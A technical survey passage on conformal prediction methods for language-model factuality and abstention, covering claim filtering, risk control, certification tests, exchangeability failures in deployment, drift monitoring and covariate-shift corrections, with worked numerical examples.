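Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced conformal factuality, which shortens an answer until it probably contains no false claim. A language model splits the answer into claims, and each claim gets a score for how likely it is to be true. One such score, frequency, is how many of five newly sampled answers to the same question contain the claim. The method deletes every claim that doesn't score above a calibrated threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into text.

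Suppose a customer asks about the warranty on a kettle, the drafter's answer contains five claims, and the threshold is 0.70.

| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warranty lasts two years. | 0.95 | Yes | Kept |
| It covers the heating element. | 0.80 | Yes | Kept |
| It covers limescale damage. | 0.60 | No | Deleted |
| Customers can claim on the website. | 0.55 | Yes | Deleted |
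| The company pays for return postage. | 0.30 | No | Deleted |

The customer receives two true claims. Both false ones are gone, but so is the true claim about the website.

To set the threshold, people mark every claim in, say, 99 calibration answers as true or false. For each answer the method records the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these records. The kettle answer's record would be 0.60, so any threshold of at least 0.60 removes all its errors. By the rank argument, a new answer's record is no higher than the threshold with a probability of at least 90%. In general,

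P(no false claim remains in the answer) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is an average over all prompts and calibration sets, and it requires exchangeability. Because an answer with every claim deleted counts as free of false claims, the method can reach any error rate that the size of the calibration set allows, whereas sets of sampled answers cannot go below a minimum risk level. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that deleting claims may leave answers uninformative or empty. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, only nine of those answers may keep a false claim, so the tenth most confident error sets the confidence cutoff for deleting claims from every customer's answer.

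The method is still conformal prediction, but the prediction set does not have to be listed. A vague statement such as "born in Kentucky" represents the set of all more specific statements that imply it, and deleting claims enlarges this set.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and checked every claim themselves. With frequency scores, removing about half the claims raised the share of biographies without a false claim from roughly 25% to 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the claims raised it by a similar amount. Average results over 1,000 random splits were close to the target, but with only 25 calibration prompts in each split, individual results had a standard deviation of about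 9 points.

### Different promises for different prompts

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, point out that this filter deletes too much and that its guarantee holds only on average over prompts. When they applied it to more than 8,000 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, it left errors substantially more often in biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages get few views.

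They fix the uneven guarantee by making the threshold depend on features of the prompt, such as its topic. They fit the threshold by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the recorded scores as a function of those features. The guarantee then holds within each group of prompts that the developer defined in advance. Without further assumptions, a method that guaranteed coverage for each individual prompt would have to return useless answers. In the biographies, the new thresholds gave accurate coverage for both famous and obscure people by keeping more claims about the famous and fewer about the obscure.

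Cherian and colleagues first improved the score by training a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible while still meeting the group guarantees. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

They then let the guaranteed probability vary by prompt. Their method picks a probability at which about 70% of the claims can stay and reports it with the answer. In their example, a 90% guarantee for an answer about the shingles vaccine required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee preserved almost the whole answer. The reported probabilities are calibrated. Among answers with a reported probability between 60% and 65%, for instance, the share without a false claim matches the average reported probability. On medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and agreed with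 the observed shares. More than a third of the answers marked 63% still contain a false claim.

The labels behind these results are weaker than those of Mohri and Hashimoto. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the medical answers and judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Language models had also written some of the reference answers. On the biographies, the scores separated true claims from false ones so poorly that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer in their main experiments.

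### When the remaining claims no longer answer the question

Deleting claims works best when they are independent. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrongly took i⁻²⁵ to be i instead of −i, and so concluded that the sum was 3i. The filter removed both errors, leaving two correct steps but no answer to the problem.

A filter could also delete a faulty step and keep the conclusion drawn from it. In 2025, Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed coherent factuality, a variant that keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. The remaining steps form a proper argument, but the variant can't replace a deleted step with a correct one.

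Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object to editing altogether. They argue that filtering leaves many answers incomplete or unhelpful, and that a language model that repairs the text may introduce new false claims. Their method, published in June 2026, leaves each answer intact and changes the probability with which the system returns it:

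1. Sample 20 answers from the model.
2. Score each answer by multiplying the scores of its claims. Each claim's score is another model's confidence that the claim is true if the earlier ones are.
3. Discard the answers that score below a threshold τ.
4. Pick at random from what remains, which always includes the option of declining.

Declining has a fixed weight of 0.1, and the 20 answers share the other 0.9. If five answers clear the threshold τ, their combined weight is 0.225, so the system declines with probability 0.1/0.325, or about 31%. If none clears it, the system always declines. To choose τ, Emmenegger and colleagues calculate the chance of returning a false claim for every calibration prompt and apply conformal risk control. This chance can rise as τ rises, because a stricter threshold may discard a good answer before a bad one. They therefore replace the chance at each threshold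 with the highest chance at that threshold or any stricter one.

The bound on the average error rate requires exchangeable prompts and independently sampled answers. It holds for any number of samples if the deployed system picks from a fresh batch of answers of the same size as in calibration. If the system samples from the reweighted distribution another way, the bound holds only in the limit of many samples per calibration prompt.

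Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with a filter, using answers from Llama-3.3-70B. On mathematics problems, the filter very often produced incomplete solutions once the target for error-free answers reached 60%. Their method lost less, and the solutions it did give were more often complete as the target rose. On biographies, a language model judge preferred the new method's answers when it gave one, but preferred the filter overall when refusals were counted. The researchers implemented the filter themselves, and their version deletes whole sentences without smoothing the remaining text, so the original might have done better.

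On biographies, the answers the new method gave were slightly less likely than the filter's to be entirely true. This is compatible with the guarantee, because every refusal counts as an answer without errors under the guarantee.

### All prompts, answered prompts and selected outputs

Suppose the help service receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 of them and gets 80 of those wrong. Its error rate is 8% over all prompts but 40% over answered prompts. It could truthfully promise an error rate below 10%, yet each answer a customer received would have a 40% chance of being wrong.

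Conformal risk control bounds the average loss over all prompts, including those the service declines. The loss on a prompt is 1 if the service answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, and making the service stricter never raises it. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a gate this way to send an answer, withhold it or pass the question on, and bounds how often the system acts on an answer that isn't factual. Once calibrated, the gate needs only a score computed from the model's outputs, such as how closely an answer agrees with other sampled answers. Conformal abstention, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, also applies conformal risk control to the decision to decline, so its average includes declined prompts too.

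The error rate among answered prompts doesn't fit this scheme, because a stricter threshold can raise it by removing correct answers before wrong ones. A developer who wants to bound it needs a method such as Learn then Test.

Guarantees that average over selected outputs apply to batches. For example, a hospital might have a model draft 500 reports overnight and want to send some out unchecked. Conformal alignment, which Gui, Jin and Ren proposed in 2024, selects outputs so that the expected share of bad ones among those selected stays below a limit. This expected share is an average over batches, and a batch with nothing selected counts as zero. In principle, a method could select nothing in nine batches out of ten and only bad reports in the tenth, and the expected share would still be 10%.

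| Method | What counts as an error | The average it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality | An answer that still contains a false claim | All prompts, with empty answers counted as correct |
| Filter with thresholds by topic | The same | All prompts within each group defined in advance |
| Posterior sampling | The same | All prompts, with refusals counted as correct |
| Conformal abstention and similar gates | A wrong answer that the system gives | All prompts, with refusals counted as correct |
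| Learn then Test on given answers | A wrong answer that the system gives | Answered prompts only, with confidence 1 − δ |
| Conformal alignment | A bad output that the method selects | Selected outputs in a batch, averaged over batches |

### How many prompts a system has to decline

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the smallest share of prompts a system must decline to reach a target error rate among the answers it gives. Let μ be the model's average loss if it answers everything, α the target, M the largest possible loss on one prompt, and p the share of prompts the system answers. The answered prompts contribute at most αp to the average loss and the declined ones at most M(1 − p), so μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p). Rearranging gives

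share declined ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

A model that is wrong on 40 of 100 prompts must decline at least 33.3% of the prompts to reach a 10% error rate among those it answers. Declining 30 wrong answers leaves 10 errors among 70 answers, or 14%. Declining 30 would be enough for a bound over all prompts, where the corresponding minimum is (μ − α)/M.

The result requires only that α is less than both μ and M, and that the system either gives an answer unchanged or declines. It holds even for a system that can identify every wrong answer. If the company estimates μ from 1,000 test prompts, it should subtract about 4 percentage points from the minimum to allow for chance (at α = 10%, M = 1 and 90% confidence). Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave wrong answers to 44% of questions in one trivia dataset and 80% in a set of Google queries. To meet a 10% target, they would have to decline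 at least 38% of the trivia questions and 78% of the Google queries. The minimum is lower for models that make fewer errors.

GPT-4's biographies contained a false claim about 75% of the time. A system that could only accept or reject whole biographies would have to decline at least 55% of prompts to bring errors down to 20% of all prompts. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter reached about the same error rate and still returned a shortened biography in most cases, because removing doubtful claims can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

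Actual systems usually have to decline more than the minimum. One reason is that errors can be partial. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of 33%, but a system with a perfect score still has to decline 50%. Another reason is that scores are imperfect. In the extreme case, where the score is unrelated to the errors, every threshold leaves the same error rate μ among the answers given, so if μ is above α, the only valid choice is to decline everything.

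The same is true of a weakly informative score if even its highest-scoring answers have an error rate above α. A model with μ above α can meet the target only if its score picks out some answers with an error rate of at most α, and the company has to accept the refusals. Kotte calls the algebra elementary and recommends the minimum as a check before calibration.

### Certifying a threshold

Calibration must then find a threshold that meets the target. Kotte calls the procedure conformal risk control in the paper's title, but it is Learn then Test with fixed-sequence testing, applied to the error rate among answered prompts. It tests thresholds in order from the strictest, stops at the first failure, and keeps the last one that passed. The bound holds with confidence 1 − δ if the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution.

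Kotte compares several tests. Let r be the average loss among the n calibration answers above a threshold, v the variance of those losses, and L = ln(2/δ).

| Test | A threshold passes if | Error-free answers needed at α = δ = 10% | Combinations certified, out of 716 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | r + √(L/2n) ≤ α | 150 | 51 |
| Empirical Bernstein | r + √(2vL/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)) ≤ α | 71 | 72 |
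| Betting | A bettor's money grows tenfold | 49 | 80 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | The p-value recommended for Learn then Test is at most δ | 22 | 94 |

The third column follows from the formulas. In the betting test, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that the next loss will be below α. If the true average loss is α or more, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, so the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. With δ = 0.1, reaching ten units is therefore evidence that the threshold keeps the average loss below α.

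The Bernstein test is tighter than Hoeffding's only if the losses vary little. With 120 answers, each either right or wrong, it is tighter at error rates up to about 6%. At a target of 30%, Hoeffding's test certified 42 of 179 combinations and Bernstein's certified 35. The betting test certified 41, and Kotte recommends using it together with Hoeffding's.

The last column covers six open models, eight datasets, up to six scores and four targets from 5% to 20%. At the 10% target, the first three tests certified only the extraction of data into a fixed format, where the models were almost always right. Kotte attributes the failures to the minimum share of refusals. But that minimum only requires a certified threshold to decline many prompts, so a very strict threshold could still pass.

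The order of the tests probably explains part of the failure. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold that leaves at least 20 answers and stops if that threshold fails. At a 10% target, Hoeffding's test fails with fewer than 150 answers even if every one is correct, so the search ends at its first step unless the first threshold leaves at least 150. A developer could avoid this by starting at a threshold that leaves enough answers to pass. The guarantee would still hold, because the starting point would depend only on the scores and not on which answers were right.

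Over five random splits, the betting test certified 409 combinations of thresholds, and only one exceeded its target on the test data.

Kotte also considers prompts that change arbitrarily over time, and argues that no system can keep the error rate of its answers below α if it learns only whether those answers were right, because an opponent can make the first answer wrong. This argument doesn't depend on the feedback, since the opponent could do the same to a system that receives the correct answer to every prompt. Kotte's monitor, which does receive every correct answer, has a guarantee because it averages over all past answers that scored above the threshold, including those it withheld. When Kotte moved models to new datasets in 16 tests, thresholds calibrated on the old data missed the 10% target in 14. The monitor never missed it, but only because it declined every prompt.

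## Exchangeability and what breaks it in deployed language models

Kotte's thresholds failed on new datasets because the new questions were not exchangeable with the old ones. Every conformal method described so far needs exchangeability or the stronger condition of independent draws from one distribution. Both conditions can fail in a deployed language model even if the company running it changes nothing as obvious as the dataset.

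### Exchangeable, independent and identically distributed

In symbols, examples Z₁, …, Zₙ, each a prompt with its correct answer, are equally likely in every order, or exchangeable, if

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) for every reordering σ

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but examples can be exchangeable without being independent. If someone draws both cards, one at a time, from a bag holding one red and one blue card, the two possible orders are equally likely, yet the first card determines the second. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. A hidden cause, such as an unusually difficult month, therefore doesn't break exchangeability if it affects the calibration examples and the new example alike.

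Exchangeable examples all have the same distribution, but having the same distribution is not enough to guarantee conformal coverage. Suppose the calibration set contains one example, whose score is a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and the new score is always one higher, with 1 following 100. Both scores have the same uniform distribution. For a 50% coverage target, the threshold is the single calibration score. The new score is at or below it only when the calibration score is 100, so coverage is 1%.

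Shuffling a fixed dataset always makes it exchangeable, though not independent, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes. Most experiments in this field split a benchmark at random, calibrate on one part and test on the other, so exchangeability holds by construction. Coverage near the target in these experiments confirms that the software works, but gives no evidence about coverage on live traffic.

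The rank argument depends only on the scores, so only the scores need to be exchangeable. Prompts can change a good deal without harm if the correct answers keep getting similar scores.

### What counts as one example

In a chat, each question depends on the answers before it, so two turns from one chat tend to resemble each other more than turns from different chats. If a company calibrates on ten turns from each of 100 chats, those turns are not exchangeable with a turn from a new chat, so the company has to treat the whole chat as the unit. It can pick one turn at random from each calibration chat, which gives a guarantee for a random turn of a new chat. Or it can give each chat a single score, the highest that any correct answer in it received, which gives a guarantee that every set in a new chat contains a correct answer.

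A coverage guarantee for a random turn can hold even if coverage declines over the conversation. For example, coverage of 98%, 94%, 90%, 86% and 82% on five successive turns averages 90%. Similarly, a model's stated confidence can be calibrated over all turns together without being calibrated at each turn number, although *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proves that calibration at every turn number implies calibration over all turns together.

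Customers who send many prompts cause a similar problem. Suppose a company calibrates on 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 customers, and, as an extreme case, all prompts from the same customer have the same score. Average coverage for new customers is still about 90%, but the true coverage of any one threshold now has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points instead of 1, because the calibration set has only 50 independent scores. The company also has to decide whether to guarantee coverage over prompts or over customers. If one business customer sends half of all prompts, a threshold can reach 90% over prompts by covering that customer every time and everyone else 80% of the time.

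The steps of an agent's run have a fixed order, and each depends on the results of earlier ones, so they are not exchangeable. The unit for calibration is therefore the whole run, and its score can again be the highest score of any correct step. With 20 steps per run, 99 calibration runs require 1,980 labelled steps. The calibration runs must also follow the same rules as the deployed ones. If the deployed agent asks a person for help whenever its prediction set contains more than one action, its later steps will differ from those of an agent that never asks.

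### Prompts, correct answers and scores

The score of a correct answer depends on which prompt arrives, what the correct answer to that prompt is, and how the model scores it. A change in any of these can break exchangeability.

| What happens | Prompts | Correct answer to a given prompt | Model's score for a given prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new topic or group of customers | Change | Usually the same | Same |
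| New wording of the same questions | Change | Same | Same |
| New facts, such as a longer warranty | Same | Changes | Same |
| A new model, temperature or numerical precision | Same | Same | Changes |
| Calibration questions chosen for easy labelling | Differ from real ones | Differs if the choice depended on the answer | Same |
| Users who react to earlier answers | Change in response to the outputs | Usually the same | Same |

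Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, used exam questions to measure how a new topic affects coverage. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 older open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. With a 90% target, every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs. They propose a corrected threshold for such cases, and their analysis confirms that the loss of coverage depends on how far the scores shift, not on how different the prompts look.

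Rewording a question does not change its answer, but it may lead the model to give the correct answer a lower probability. Whether coverage falls depends on how sensitive the model is to wording, which varies. Lin and colleagues did not test rewording or outdated knowledge and leave both to future work.

Changes in the facts are harder to notice. If the company extends its warranty from two years to three, customers still ask about it in the same words, and a model that learned the old answer is as confident in it as before. The help service is partly protected because it puts pages from the manuals into the prompt. Once the company updates the manuals, the new warranty appears in those pages. The correct answer to a given question with given pages stays the same, so this is an ordinary change of prompt.

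A company may cause a shift itself when it builds the calibration set. Short questions with one clear answer are the cheapest to label. Suppose they make up 70% of real traffic and the company calibrates only on them. If the threshold covers 90% of them and 60% of the other questions, coverage over all traffic is 81%. Leaving out questions on which the labellers disagreed causes a shift that is harder to detect, because the choice depends on the answers and can't be seen from the prompts alone. ConU had a version of this problem, since its proof covered only questions for which the model had produced a correct sample.

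When users react to the answers they get, future prompts depend on past outputs. Suppose 100 customers each ask one question, and 90 receive a set with a correct answer and leave. The other ten each ask twice more and get no correct answer either time. The service has now failed on 30 of 120 prompts, so its coverage is 75% per prompt, compared with 90% on first questions. Calibrating on the complete log, including repeats, helps only until the company installs the new threshold, because the log records how customers behaved under the old one. Some users also deliberately search for prompts that the system handles badly, which matters most for guarantees about harmful behavior.

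### A change of temperature or precision

A change of settings can undo the calibration even when the questions, answers and trained model stay the same. Two such settings are temperature and precision, the number of bits used to store each of the model's internal numbers. Operators often reduce precision to save memory. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, at every combination of three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). They used four datasets in which the model chooses from a fixed list of options, with 2,500 to 8,000 calibration questions each. The conformal score was 1 minus the option's probability, and the target coverage was 90%.

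In their main experiment, the models answered test questions at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, while calibration used each of the 12 settings in turn. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models. The last column uses the least favorable calibration setting for each model.

| Dataset | Calibrated at the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
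| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Temperature explains much of this. At temperature 1, probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 and a cutoff of 0.14 give a set of three options, as in the earlier multiple-choice example. At temperature 0.5, the same model gives about 0.60, 0.27, 0.12 and 0.01, so the third option drops out even though the model ranks the answers in the same order. On MMLU-Pro, the sets contained 7.1 options on average when the settings matched and 4.0 when they didn't, so a buyer who compared only set sizes would have preferred the mismatched version, even though the mismatch breaks the guarantee.

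The loss in coverage was small on MobileActions, where one option was usually enough for 90% coverage, but hard to predict on other datasets. On DBpedia-14, average coverage under mismatched calibration was 79.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and 94.6%, which is too high, for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. When Doula and Mühlhäuser also varied the deployment temperature and kept the models at 4 bits, worst-case coverage on that dataset ranged from 22% to 89% across models.

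They conclude that temperature and precision can each cause the failure alone, but their averages don't establish this for precision. Of the 11 mismatched settings for a given use, nine differ in temperature and only two differ in precision alone, so the averages mostly reflect temperature. Averaging over all three precisions in use, instead of fixing it at 4 bits, raised the mismatched average on MMLU-Pro only from 63.9% to 64.8%.

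For questions with a fixed list of answers, the repair takes little work. The company reruns the calibration questions at the new setting and recomputes the threshold, and the old labels remain valid. But it has to know that the setting changed, and it may not if another company hosts the model.

### Reusing labels from another model

Free text takes more work to recalibrate, because people label the claims that a particular model wrote, and a new model writes different ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer reuses old labels. It studies conformal factuality, which deletes doubtful claims from an answer, in systems that receive a reference text with each question. A search step would normally find that text, but the researchers supplied one that was sufficient to answer the question, to exclude search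 errors.

Chen and colleagues used biographies, competition mathematics and questions from Google searches. For each, they set the threshold once with 50 examples that GPT-4 had written and Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand, and once with 50 questions answered by the open model they then tested. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. They present these results as graphs and describe the drop only as significant.

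With Qwen3-4B, some scores based on a small model that checks each claim against the reference text held up under the shift, but filtering with them removed many more true claims. The same scores did worse with Llama-3.2-3B, so a developer can't count on them. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must come from the same answering model and scoring method as the deployed system.

The comparison changes the labeller as well as the model that wrote the answers. People labelled the GPT-4 examples and GPT-5-nano labelled the rest, so the standard for a "true" claim probably shifted too. On 200 claims from biographies, GPT-5-nano agreed with each of two students about 77% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. Also, with 50 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a small shortfall in one run could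 be chance.

In a second experiment, GPT-5-nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers into plausible errors, keeping a rewritten claim only if it judged that it might have made the error itself. The threshold came from answers without planted errors. As the share of planted errors rose, the share of error-free answers dropped sharply, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. An answer with even one surviving error is not error-free, which helps explain the steep drop. If an answer contains two planted errors and the filter misses each with a probability of 20%, independently, at least one survives 36% of the time.

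The planted claims represent irrelevant or misleading material that causes a model to make errors. Real distracting documents might cause fewer errors, or errors that are easier to detect, so the experiment is better evidence about how the filter performs than about how often retrieval systems fail.

Chen and colleagues then also planted errors in the calibration answers, while keeping 25% in the test answers. The results stayed far below the target with 10% in calibration, but the filter met the target again with 25%, as expected under exchangeability. However, the stricter threshold left many more answers empty, and the developer would have to know the rate of such errors in advance.

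### Testing exchangeability in use

A company can test for some violations of exchangeability, usually with conformal p-values. Whenever the correct answer to a new prompt becomes known, the company computes that answer's score. The p-value is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. If the examples are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

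As in Kotte's betting test, the company can then bet against the p-values being evenly spread. It starts with a stake of 1, doubles it whenever a p-value is 0.1 or less, and multiplies it by 8/9 otherwise. Under exchangeability the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. *WATCH* (2025) uses such bets, called conformal test martingales, to monitor deployed AI systems. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reports that all known tests of this kind, which examine data as they arrive, rest on the same idea.

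A p-value of 0.1 or less roughly means that a 90% prediction set missed the correct answer. With a large calibration set, if coverage falls to 70% as soon as the test begins, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 37 labelled answers. If coverage falls only to 85%, this takes about 1,200. The stake also shrinks while coverage stays at 90%, so after 1,000 such answers even a fall to 70% takes about 330 answers to detect. Variants that measure growth from the stake's lowest point avoid this delay, but they can only limit how often false alarms occur, since some are bound to happen over a long enough period.

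The test can also miss failures because it uses only the p-values, which can look fine when coverage drops to 80% for half of the customers and rises to 100% for the other half. *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that the tests are limited to p-values because a fair bet on the complete data can never gain or lose anything under exchangeability, so it has no power.

The main practical obstacle is that the test needs correct answers. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes adding evidence each time the correct answer becomes known, which happens automatically for a weather forecast but not for a question about a warranty. Customer complaints reveal some errors, but they are a selected sample, and a test based on them would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. The company would have to pay people to label a random sample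 of live prompts. Tracking only the prompts or the sizes of the prediction sets requires no labels and could reveal a new topic or a changed sampling temperature, but not a change in the warranty period.

A test that raises no alarm therefore shows only that its particular bet has not produced enough evidence against exchangeability from the answers labelled so far. A company that cares mainly about coverage can estimate it more directly by counting misses in a recent random sample. If 20 of 200 labelled sets lack a correct answer, the true coverage for that period is probably between 85% and 94%, though a later update to the model would make that range out of date.

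## Guarantees that allow for distribution shift

A company that finds its prompts have changed can label new ones and recalibrate, but its service keeps answering customers in the meantime. Several methods preserve some guarantee during a shift. Each replaces exchangeability with another assumption, and most also need larger prediction sets or feedback on past answers.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

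The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Once the threshold is fixed, "the set contains the correct answer" is an event. If d is the distance between the calibration distribution and the distribution in use, its probability can therefore fall by at most d:

coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 85%. The bound covers every kind of change, whether in the prompts, the correct answers or the model's scores, but it requires the new example to be independent of the calibration set. In the earlier example where the new score was always one higher than the calibration score, coverage was only 1% even though the two distributions were identical.

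The distance is rarely known. Estimating it requires correct answers to many new prompts, and anyone who has those can recalibrate instead. Comparing only the prompts doesn't help much. If every customer started opening with a greeting, no new prompt would match an old one, so the distance between the prompt distributions would be 1. The bound would then guarantee nothing, even though the model's scores might hardly have changed. The bound also holds with the distance between the score distributions, which can be much smaller, but measuring that requires correct answers too.

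A company can instead assume a limit on the distance and choose a robust threshold, which works for every distribution within that limit. If the limit is 0.05, the company calibrates for 95% coverage and keeps at least 90%. With 99 calibration examples, the threshold moves from the 90th to the 95th smallest score. If the limit is 0.1, the company has to calibrate for 100%, which means returning every possible answer however many examples it has.

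A less drastic approach is to limit how much more common any kind of example can become. If no kind becomes more than B times as common as it was in calibration, the error rate can rise at most B-fold. A company that expects at most a doubling can calibrate for 95% coverage and keep at least 90%, even if the mix of familiar questions changes a lot. The limit doesn't allow for kinds of questions that the calibration distribution never produces. With either approach, the old calibration data can't show whether the assumed limit is right.

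### Weights from the mix of prompts

If the company knows how the mix of prompts has changed, it can correct for the change instead of preparing for the worst. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the distribution of prompts changes while the correct answer to any given prompt follows the same distribution as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Let w(x) be the ratio of how common prompt x is now to how common it was in calibration. The method gives calibration example i the weight

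w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new prompt. The remaining weight goes to an imaginary score of infinity, which stands in for the new example's unknown score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the scores up to and including it carry at least 1 − α of the weight. Without a shift, every ratio is 1 and the result is the ordinary threshold.

Suppose the help service calibrated on 100 questions, 80 about warranties and 20 about repairs. Repairs now make up half of all questions.

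| | Warranty | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calibration questions | 80% | 20% |
| Share of questions now | 50% | 50% |
| Ratio w | 0.625 | 2.5 |

Repair questions are harder, and the nine highest calibration scores all come from them. The ordinary threshold for 90% coverage is the 91st smallest score, so those nine scores are above it. Judging by the calibration set, the service misses 45% of repair questions, so overall coverage drops to about 77.5% when they make up half of the traffic.

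With weights, the total weight for a new repair question is 80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 102.5, and at most a tenth of that, 10.25, may lie above the threshold. The imaginary score accounts for 2.5 of this, and the remaining 7.75 is enough for three repair scores. The threshold rises to the 97th smallest score, the service misses about 15% of repair questions, and overall coverage is about 92.5%. The threshold is the same for a new warranty question.

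Tibshirani and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α if the ratio is exactly right. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the company needs to know only that a repair question counts four times as much as a warranty question. Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. The usual formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 64 here, so the 100 examples are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones.

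The method gives little information about prompts that were rare in the calibration data. In the example, a new question with a ratio above about 11 would take more than 10% of the total weight by itself, so the method would return every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help the customer.

Real prompts also don't fall into two categories with known frequencies. One can train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and calculate the ratios from its probabilities, but Lin and colleagues consider this infeasible for raw text because there are too many possible prompts.

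Thresholds by group, like those Cherian and colleagues use to filter claims, avoid the ratio. Cherian and colleagues note that their guarantee can also be read as robustness to a class of covariate shifts. If coverage is at least 90% for warranty questions and at least 90% for repair questions, it is at least 90% for any mix of the two. The company doesn't have to know the new mix, but it must define the right groups in advance and have enough labels in each. With only 20 labeled repair questions, the true coverage of the repair threshold has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

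### Weights fixed in advance

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, drop the assumption that correct answers stay the same. The company chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data, for example a lower weight for older examples. The new example gets weight 1. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

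Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after example i and the new example are swapped. If the data are exchangeable, the swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds. The bound requires no assumption about how the data arose, but it is useful only if the weighted average of the distances is small.

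Suppose the company has 500 calibration examples from this month, which match current traffic, and 500 from last year, whose distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from that of current traffic. If all examples are independent, a swap moves two of them to positions with a different distribution, so dᵢ can be as high as 0.2 for last year's examples. With equal weights, a 90% target then guarantees only 80% coverage. Giving last year's examples a weight of 0.1 raises the guarantee to about 88%. The weighted calibration set is equivalent to about 600 equally weighted examples, so the 500 old ones add only about 100.

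The company can't compute these figures in practice because the distances are still as hard to measure. The bound mainly shows why it makes sense to favor recent or similar examples, and how bad the result can be if those examples turn out to be unrepresentative.

### Correcting the threshold after every answer

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different approach in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It makes no assumption about the data and corrects the threshold from experience. The method starts with a working error rate α₁ = α and, after each answer, sets

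αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The next threshold aims at coverage 1 − αₜ₊₁. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.018, which makes the sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.002. One miss therefore cancels nine hits.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, restate the resulting guarantee. After T answers, the average error rate differs from α by at most

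(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (Tγ)

With the same numbers, this is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 answers and about half a point after 10,000. The bound holds because αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every answer and can't miss, and if αₜ exceeds 1, it returns nothing and must miss. Each step moves αₜ by γ times the difference between α and the error, so the sum of these differences is also bounded.

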